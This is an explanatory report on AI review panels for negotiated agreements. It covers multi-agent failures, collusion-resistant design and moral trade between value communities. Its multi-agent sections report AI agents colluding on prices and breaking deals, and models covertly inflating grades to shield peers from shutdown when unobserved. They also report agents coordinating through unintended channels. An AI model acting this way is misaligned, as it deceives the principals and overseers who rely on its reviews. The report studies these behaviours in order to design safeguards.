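In prover–estimator debate too, the estimator can express doubt about claims it can't check, but it will confidently accept a false claim if it shares the prover's mistaken assumption. Rewards also can't supply missing information, so the attacker, like any reviewer, needs the principal's list of agreed points and access to the relevant law. The attacker may also need to come from another developer, since a copy of the defender has learned from the same training data.

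## Agents that follow one another or collude

A panel or debate helps only while its members judge independently. Most of the error correlations reported so far came from models that answered alone. When AI systems can read each other's messages, one system's mistake can spread to the rest, and a system that has noticed a problem may drop it because the others don't see one. The systems may also find that they all do better by judging each other leniently.

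Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes what happened when the company put groups of its Claude models to work on shared decisions, markets and software projects.

### Facts that the group has but doesn't use

One experiment used a hidden-profile task, which psychologists devised in the 1980s to study group decisions. Together, the group's members have all the facts they need, but the facts they all know point to the wrong choice. The facts that would correct it are scattered among the members, each known to only one.

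Suppose four delegates must recommend one of two leases for a clinic. All four know the same three advantages of lease A, and each knows one drawback of A that the others don't. If every point counts equally, each delegate sees three points in favor and one against, so all four prefer A. But together they know of three advantages and four drawbacks, so lease B is better.

In Anthropic's version, four copies of a model discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Over 400 trials, groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so the weaker groups did about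 as well as random voting.

According to Anthropic, AI agents working in a group either never mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Human groups behave similarly, and *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that they talk far more about what everyone knows than about what one member knows. It also summarizes *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), which tested 15 models from four families. Groups often failed to combine their facts, and bigger models or better reasoners were not reliably better at it. Among Anthropic's newer models, groups of more capable models did do better, but even the Mythos 5 groups fell well short of a single agent that had all the facts.

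Delegates that discuss a draft before voting are in the same position, especially if each negotiated a different part of it. One may know that the supplier refused to promise a repair time, and another may know that it withdrew a price guarantee. Their unanimous vote would look like strong evidence for signing. Skipping the discussion wouldn't help, because each delegate would still weigh three advantages against the one drawback it knows about.

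Collecting the facts works better. Each delegate can list all the information it has for and against the draft before it sees the others' lists, and a reviewer that took no part in the negotiation can then read them all. That reviewer is in roughly the same position as Anthropic's single agent, except that it also receives any false claims the delegates picked up from the counterparty.

### One source in four that lies

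In a separate test of a similar risk, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it couldn't observe. The agent relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out from contradictions between the reports. As Anthropic raised the rate of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

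A delegate that has believed a counterparty's false claim misleads its colleagues as the lying scout does, even though it reports in good faith. Anthropic points out that ignoring the one member who knows the decisive fact and believing a liar call for opposite corrections. Trusting colleagues more corrects the first failure but worsens the second, and more suspicion does the reverse.

A reviewer can partly avoid this dilemma by checking the claim instead of judging who made it. If only one delegate reports that the repair guarantee excludes the scanner's most expensive part, the reviewer can check the draft. This takes longer than counting how many delegates agree, and it doesn't work for claims that aren't written down, such as a remark about what the supplier will accept next year.

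### Dissent that nobody hears

Discussion can still beat a simple vote if enough of the agents who are right speak up. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how many must speak up. In every round, they asked each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, a private one. An agent withholds dissent when it privately disagrees with the majority but publicly gives the majority's answer.

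Their model starts with a group in which only a small minority is right. In each round, a share *c* of that minority withholds its view, and a fraction *a* of those agents come to believe the answer they gave. The others speak up, and their dissent wins agents over at a net rate γ. From one round to the next, the minority is multiplied by

1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × γ.

The minority grows only if *c*, the share who withhold their dissent, is below γ / (γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. The minority grows by 16% a round if 40% withhold their dissent, but if 70% do, it shrinks by 17% a round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

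In hidden-profile tests with nine models, groups gained less from discussion the more their withholding rate exceeded their own threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other task sets. Telling the agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. A principal can therefore improve a discussion with little effort by asking for disagreement.

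The instruction isn't enough by itself. Models that reasoned before answering voiced more of their dissent, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own answer. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. Mansuri and colleagues ran all the agents in a group on the same model, so they didn't test whether a group of different models would do better.

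If the agents in a mixed group know who made whom, they can be swayed more by members of their own group than by others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

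Adding one peer with the right answer could make the model more likely to follow a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer came from the other group, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time. So on a panel with three reviewers from one developer and one from another, a correct objection from the outsider might make the other three more confident in their mistake.

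Reasoning helped in this experiment, halving the unlabelled figure to 6.7% and removing most of the effects of the labels. This is consistent with the hidden-profile result, because each model here had the whole question and could work out the answer alone, whereas reasoning can't supply a fact that only another agent knows. In either case, a principal can remove the developers' names from anything the reviewers read.

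### Price floors by the third round

Agents can also act alike without exchanging messages. When 30 copies of a model started on a software project at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Copies told to write a story on any subject repeatedly chose the same title. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

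Such similarity makes it easier to collude. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximize its own profit. A seller can win customers by slightly undercutting the others, which should push prices down towards cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

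Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. The company counts this as collusion too. But it doesn't report how high the prices were, and sellers that compete honestly can also end up charging the same price.

In the pricing game, the agents' collusion benefited the sellers they worked for at the buyers' expense. In a negotiated deal, collusion would harm the agents' own principals. Agents on both sides that earn a reward for closing might settle on a draft that serves neither principal, and a reviewer that tends to avoid conflict might approve it. The pricing game shows how quickly agents can coordinate, but it is weaker evidence that they would coordinate against the people they represent.

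### Can collusion be designed out?

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report that people can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust, even systems far more capable than people. He argued that collusion needs favorable conditions, which designers can remove. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* republishes the argument with new comments. The table lists his conditions for collusion, with the equivalent for a review panel in the last column.

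| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | For a review panel |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several reviewers |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails if one refuses | Any-objection rule |
| Similar systems | Different histories and opposed aims | Different developers, with some reviewers attacking the draft |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | No contact before the reports are in |
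| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, hard to observe | One private report per draft, no memory of earlier deals |
| Everyone knows all this | No shared knowledge of the situation | Reviewers don't know who else is on the panel |

Anthropic's pricing game had most of the conditions in the first column. The sellers were few, ran on similar models, had the same kind of goal and met repeatedly in a market where everyone could see the prices. Removing the private channel changed only one condition, so the result is consistent with Drexler's argument, but it is a reason not to rely on a ban on messages alone. The risk that one member would refuse was not enough to prevent collusion either, since a single seller could have broken the price floor by undercutting it.

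Anthropic's agents were all Claude models, so the game couldn't show whether mixing different models helps. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four sellers set prices 200 times without any contact, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Lee measured profits on a scale where 0 is the level in a competitive market and 1 is the level under a monopoly.

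| Models running the four sellers | Average collusion score |
|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude, two each | 0.92 |
| Claude only | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 |
| Claude and DeepSeek, two each | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 |
| One of each, including GPT | 0.02 |

The highest score came from a mixture of two developers' models. The Gemini model always opened at a price of 3.00 and the Claude model at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05, and neither reacted much to rivals once prices had settled. Prices stayed high without a common developer or a plan to keep them high. Markets with only OpenAI's model scored −0.15 because most of their prices drifted so high that buyers left, not because the sellers were competing.

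Across all combinations, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, even that result depends on the statistical test. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same one. Outside enforcement reduced the collusion, but a written prohibition didn't.

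Other conditions on Drexler's list have better support. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents ended up 36% above the competitive benchmark, four 11% above it and five only 3%. Two agents reached 22%, but this fell to 7% when they had access to different data. Language models also failed to collude with a much simpler kind of learning program, which couldn't interpret their attempts to cooperate. However, language models differ far more from that kind of program than two developers' language models differ from each other.

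Opposed aims also seem to matter. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run vending machines for a simulated year, each with the goal of earning more than the others. They could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The models made a deal even though they came from three developers, but their rivalry gave each a reason to break it.

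Skeptics of Drexler's approach argue that highly capable systems could collude without communicating. If they all gain from cooperating, each can predict what the others will do and act accordingly. The identical branch names are a primitive version of this. The argument is weaker when one reviewer's gain is another's loss, but nobody has tested it on systems as capable as those Drexler had in mind.

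The any-objection rule protects less well against collusion when reviewers are similar, just as it does against honest mistakes. If five reviewers could all gain by approving a bad draft, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, all five will approve it 17% of the time if they decide independently and 70% of the time if they always decide alike.

### Critics that protect other agents

A reviewer may also protect a delegate when it has nothing to gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that affected whether another AI agent would be shut down. In some tasks, the model graded the other agent's work, and a failing grade meant shutdown. All eight models, from six developers, sometimes acted to protect the other agent, although nobody had asked them to. They did so more for agents that had been cooperative in the past. Fortune's *AI models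 will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they didn't.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests with five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, though its size sometimes differed considerably from the original. When the replication replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the critics were about equally protective. They seem reluctant to harm any colleague, which is a less alarming explanation than loyalty among AI systems, but the effect on a review would be the same.

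A critic that protects another agent may know that the work is bad, which makes this different from judges' preference for models that make similar mistakes. In the replication, two Kimi models usually acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were departing from their instructions. Using a reviewer from another developer therefore doesn't prevent this by itself. Telling the reviewer nothing about the delegate's record or what an objection would mean for the delegate helps more, but then the reviewer can't look more closely at the work of a delegate that has failed before.

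### Sealed reviews and their costs

In a sealed review, each reviewer submits its objections before seeing anyone else's, so the majority can't influence them. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting independent judgments first for the same reason. The sealed report also preserves a reviewer's original objections if the reviewer later changes its mind.

Keeping reviewers separate loses whatever they could have worked out together. An Anthropic experiment suggests how large that loss can be. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents that searched separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing and could search more widely. On the code that both searched, their results per unit of computing were similar. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed nine that the separate agents had found.

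A panel can get some of both benefits if its reviewers submit sealed reports before holding a discussion. Reviewers should then be able to add objections but not withdraw them, so that only a person can dismiss one. This procedure requires more model calls, and someone has to check every false alarm. It also doesn't solve the hidden-profile problem unless every reviewer receives the delegates' lists of facts.

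Keeping the reviewer away from the delegates prevents the gradual agreement that developed between the manager and the shopkeeper in Anthropic's shop. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers modest support for using a separate session. A model that reviewed its work in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. It scored 21.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in the session that had produced it. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly lower than the fresh-session score, so separation has a clear benefit only when compared with repeated review in the same session.

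A reviewer that has no contact with the delegates can't ask them why a clause is there. It can send written questions through the principal, but this is slower and takes up a person's time. The separation also has to hold in practice. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases from 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated through channels not intended for that purpose. Someone has to check what the reviewers and delegates can both reach, and maintaining separate systems costs money.

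Rewards can discourage reviewers from staying silent about problems. Suppose a reviewer gains 20 points for an objection that proves right and loses one for a false alarm. Objecting then raises its expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/21, or about 5%. Splitting the 20 points among all who raise the same objection would favor reviewers that find what others miss, and would give each reviewer a reason to break an agreement to stay silent. Both rules would also produce more far-fetched objections.

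It is hard to establish which objections were right. If the parties delete a clause, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, so reviewers are in effect rewarded for persuading a person. Planting defects in drafts avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of objection the tester thought of. A principal that uses ready-made models also can't retrain them. It can only keep the reviewers with the best records, and it needs many past drafts to tell whether a good record was luck.

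## Reviewing a settlement between rival value communities

The hardest use proposed for AI review is checking a permanent settlement between value communities over the far future. If the reviewer misses one concession, a community could lose most of what it cares about. A principal that signs hundreds of leases can record how well its reviewers do, but a permanent settlement offers no such record.

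### Trade between people who disagree about what is good

Communities with opposed values can trade instead of fighting over every issue. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants less animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each gives up something fairly minor and thinks the world is better for the trade.

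Even direct opponents can trade. Two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, provided both think well of it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the idea to the whole reachable universe. If most people want a good future by ordinary standards and a small group wants as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such bargains easier by providing delegates to search for them and unbreakable contracts.

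They also describe several dangers. A majority could ban things that only a minority values. A party could also make threats. For example, one that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a party that does care hands over resources. Forethought warns that even a small risk of someone carrying out such a threat could destroy much of the expected value, because on many moral views bad outcomes weigh more than good ones. An unbreakable contract removes the problem of trust, but it also makes a missed concession permanent.

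### A constructed example

The following settlement is invented. The Growers want as many happy lives as possible, and most of their people will be digital minds running on computers. The Keepers want nature to remain untouched. The two communities agree to divide the resources of 1,000 distant galaxies equally, and the draft adds four common rules:

- Both communities must keep every protected being from serious harm. A protected being is "any organism that can feel".
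- Anything the agreement doesn't mention belongs to whoever first puts it to use.
- A two-thirds majority of everyone living under the agreement can amend it.
- The equal division takes effect when a survey of all 1,000 galaxies is complete. Until then, each community may use what it reaches.

The definition of a protected being harms both sides. Wild animals can feel, so the Keepers would have to protect them from predators, parasites and hunger, and their galaxies would no longer be untouched. A digital mind isn't an organism, so the rule wouldn't protect most of the Growers' people. To raise both objections, a reviewer would have to know that the Keepers regard rescuing a wild animal as damage and that the Growers count digital minds as people.

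The rule that unmentioned resources go to whoever uses them favors the Growers, because the Keepers value things by leaving them alone. Suppose a tenth of all resources lie outside the listed galaxies, in stray stars and gas. The Growers eventually take all of it, which, added to their 45% from the listed galaxies, gives them 55% of the total. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know what the list leaves out and that "use" excludes leaving things alone, which is all the Keepers want to do.

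Requiring a two-thirds majority can fail to protect a minority if one community grows faster than the other. If each community starts with a million members, and the Growers' numbers rise by 1% a year while the Keepers' stay level, the Growers will have two thirds of the votes after 70 years and can then rewrite the division itself. It would take far less time if they could copy digital minds. A reviewer therefore needs a population forecast, or at least has to notice that one side's main aim is to multiply.

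The starting date matters because only the Growers will use anything before the survey ends. If they use 20% of the listed resources by then, the two sides split the remaining 80% equally, and the Growers end up with 60%. To object, a reviewer would need an engineering estimate of how fast the Growers could expand, and couldn't get one from any statement of the Keepers' values.

The effects of the rules also compound. If a tenth of the resources are unlisted and a fifth of the rest are gone before the survey ends, the Keepers get half of what remains, or 0.5 × 0.8 × 90% = 36% of the total, before any amendments to the agreement. A careful counterparty could spread the same effect over many more clauses.

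A capable reviewer could probably find three of these problems by working out what each side would own if the other used every right it had. That method would not reveal the problem with the definition, because only the Keepers can tell a reviewer that they count saving an animal as a loss.

### What a reviewer can't look up

Galaxies have no market price for a reviewer to consult, so the natural comparison is with what would happen if the communities made no deal. That outcome is hard to establish. Ord calls part of the difficulty counterfactual trust. In his example, Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know. Similarly, the Growers might promise never to enter a galaxy that they could never have reached. If the Keepers gave something up in return, they would get nothing for it, and a reviewer couldn't tell this from the wording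 of the promise.

A party can also make the no-deal outcome worse on purpose. Ord mentions someone who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. If the Growers threatened to fill the Keepers' favorite galaxies with factories, almost any settlement would look like an improvement. A reviewer therefore needs a description of the no-deal outcome from before the bargaining began.

There are also no earlier settlements to measure a miss rate on, so testers would have to invent some and plant defects in them. The parties couldn't apply what they learned to a later settlement either. A company that discovers a bad renewal clause can remove it from its next contract, but the Keepers might discover the effect of the amendment rule after 70 years and have no other galaxies to bargain over.

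The communities have written down only part of their values, and they may not have decided some of the rest yet. Forethought describes "free parameters" in ethics, questions that a moral view leaves open. Two people might both accept classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what size or type of brain produces them most efficiently. The Growers' phrase "happy lives" doesn't resolve these questions, so if the draft defines happiness in a way that suits the Keepers, a reviewer with only that phrase to go on has no basis for objecting.

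According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people bargaining today might be content with goods they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may still want things of which more is always better. A community could therefore sign away resources that it doesn't yet know it will want.

Finally, a settlement can harm people who aren't party to it. Ord notes that a moral trade is only sure to be better by the standards of the parties who make it. If the Growers and the Keepers each instruct their reviewers to look after their own side, no reviewer is responsible for objecting on anyone else's behalf.

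### How alike models' values are

A reviewer has to fill any gap in the brief with its own assumptions. If models from all developers make the same assumptions about what matters, the reviewers on a panel will all overlook the same values. The error correlations measured on exam questions and sentence pairs are little evidence of whether models share these assumptions, because those tasks had agreed answers.

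Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models in detail on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 71% and 82%, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers were about weaving. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

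Those percentages are less alarming than they sound. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure on answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 70% to 72%, so the bottom of the range in *Artificial Hivemind* is about what different ideas would produce. The paper still found some convergence. Pairs of answers to the same request passed the 80% mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, and the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. But neither paper compared the models with people, who may use the river metaphor just as often.

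Studies of moral judgment bear more directly on a settlement, and some include people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 short moral cases to seven models and five human annotators, with three annotators judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on the verdict 91% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The difference was much larger for the moral principles they gave as reasons. The table shows the average overlap, which is the number of principles both members of a pair chose divided by the number either chose.

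| | Two people | Two of the three frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 42.0% | 68.7% | 35.0% |
| Duties and excuses | 26.5% | 47.8% | 23.5% |

In one case, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. In the cases about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, but the models cited it far less. This gap is worrying if models are to review an agreement that consists of promises. The five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group would probably have agreed with each other even less.

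Models' moral judgments seem to match people's least where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared how often commenters and models found the behavior acceptable in 1,618 personal dilemmas from an internet forum. The ten models, all now old, came close to the commenters when nearly all of them agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points and a panel of different models by about 30, so mixing models helped only slightly. Models' ten most-mentioned values made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of mentions for models and 5.5% for people.

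Models tend to neglect unusual or contested values. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found that models asked for the moral of a story overused widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and underused power and hedonism. Readers still preferred the models' morals to those written by people. A community might also like a reviewer's summary of its values even if the summary leaves out what makes the community unusual.

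The largest comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot replies they preferred, and had 21 models answer the same everyday requests. People's preferences ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

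There is evidence on the other side. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two good values and gave them to 12 models from four developers. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of these requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The value put first tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for the OpenAI models and Grok. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found consistent differences between developers in a small sample, but the more capable models in that sample were further from the human baseline.

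These findings are compatible, because models can differ from each other and still all be far from a particular community. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that, across ten countries, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all gave more individualist advice on personal dilemmas than the countries' own survey answers would suggest, although Gemini did so less. Models from several developers would probably disagree in useful ways about the Growers' and Keepers' settlement. But all of them might still approve a rule that protects animals from harm, because preventing harm is among the reasons that models and people give most often. Nobody has tested this on a settlement.

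### A reviewer that the community briefs or trains

A reviewer doesn't have to share the Keepers' values, as long as it can predict what they would object to. Models seem able to represent many values that they don't express by default. In the 15,000-person survey study, a model told to write four replies that "represent diverse values" expressed traditional values in at least one of them in 60% of cases, compared with 15% when four replies were simply sampled. Russo and colleagues gave models lists of the values that people tend to mention on each topic. This improved the match with people's judgments by 64.3%, but increased the variety of values in the models' answers by only 13.1%.

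A written brief is therefore worth having, but reviewers may interpret it differently. In the stress test of model specifications, three frontier models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. A community could have several models apply its brief to hundreds of invented cases, such as whether a ranger may treat a sick deer, and then settle the cases on which the models disagree. Members should also answer some of the cases on which the models agree, since the models may share a blind spot.

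Training a reviewer on the community's own choices helps more, but only if the options include ones that reflect the community's values. In the usual method, people compare several replies and the model is trained towards those they prefer. In the *Cultivating Pluralism* experiments, this largely failed to teach traditional values when the replies came from 21 different models, because so few of the replies expressed such values. All the training methods did better with deliberately varied replies from a single model. If every draft clause the Keepers see requires them to rescue animals, their choices will never reveal that they object to rescue, so someone has to think of including a clause that forbids it.

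A community's own reviewer can miss what the community has overlooked. It may also make the same mistakes as the delegate if both learned from the same brief, as in the snowboard case. Members also disagree. Some Keepers might want to save a species from an asteroid, and a reviewer trained on the majority's choices would not raise the minority's objections. It therefore makes sense to add this reviewer to a panel of general reviewers under the any-objection rule rather than replace them.

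### A neutral system that learns both sides' interests

A reviewer for one side can only guess what the other side would accept in place of a bad clause. A neutral system could find out by talking to both in confidence. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested this with 344 people recruited online, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 based on how good the final deal was for them. Both members of a pair could earn the full bonus.

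In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, after the pair reached an agreement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side separately for three minutes about what it wanted. A second AI agent read both interviews and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. Negotiation researchers call this a post-settlement settlement, which Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985.

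The timing is meant to make people more open. A buyer who needs the address by Friday will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention it, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time after winning, but only 42% of the time when asked beforehand.

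Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and fairness ratings averaged 5.55, compared with 4.84. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, such as when to pay and who handles the transfer. Every proposal included such terms, but only 16% of these pairs' original agreements did.

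This is encouraging, because earlier software for the same purpose rarely helped. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. But the new experiment used a single scenario with low stakes. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, or from having been told that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". The researchers also measured how people felt about the deal, not what it was worth to them. 87% of pairs accepted, which shows that both sides thought they had lost nothing, but the employees in Anthropic's market often failed to notice when they had lost something.

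In the constructed settlement, a neutral system could learn that the Keepers regard rescuing animals as damage and that the Growers don't mind what happens to animals in the Keepers' galaxies. It could then exempt those galaxies from the rule without making either side worse off. Like the proposals in the experiment, it could keep the equal division and revise the surrounding terms, where all four concessions were hidden.

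An AI reviewer would depend on what the communities chose to tell it. Communities that expect to bargain over other matters have a reason to keep their priorities secret even after a first agreement, unlike the buyer of a web address, who will probably never meet the seller again. A leak would also be far more damaging than in a web address sale. A single neutral system applies one model's assumptions to both sides, so if it fails to ask about wild animals, for example, neither community gets an exemption concerning them.

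Requiring both sides to accept the new terms protects them only if each understands what those terms do. Each term the neutral system adds could contain a hidden concession, even if nobody intended one. Each community would therefore need its own reviewers to check the proposal before accepting it, and the first agreement would stay in force if they objected.
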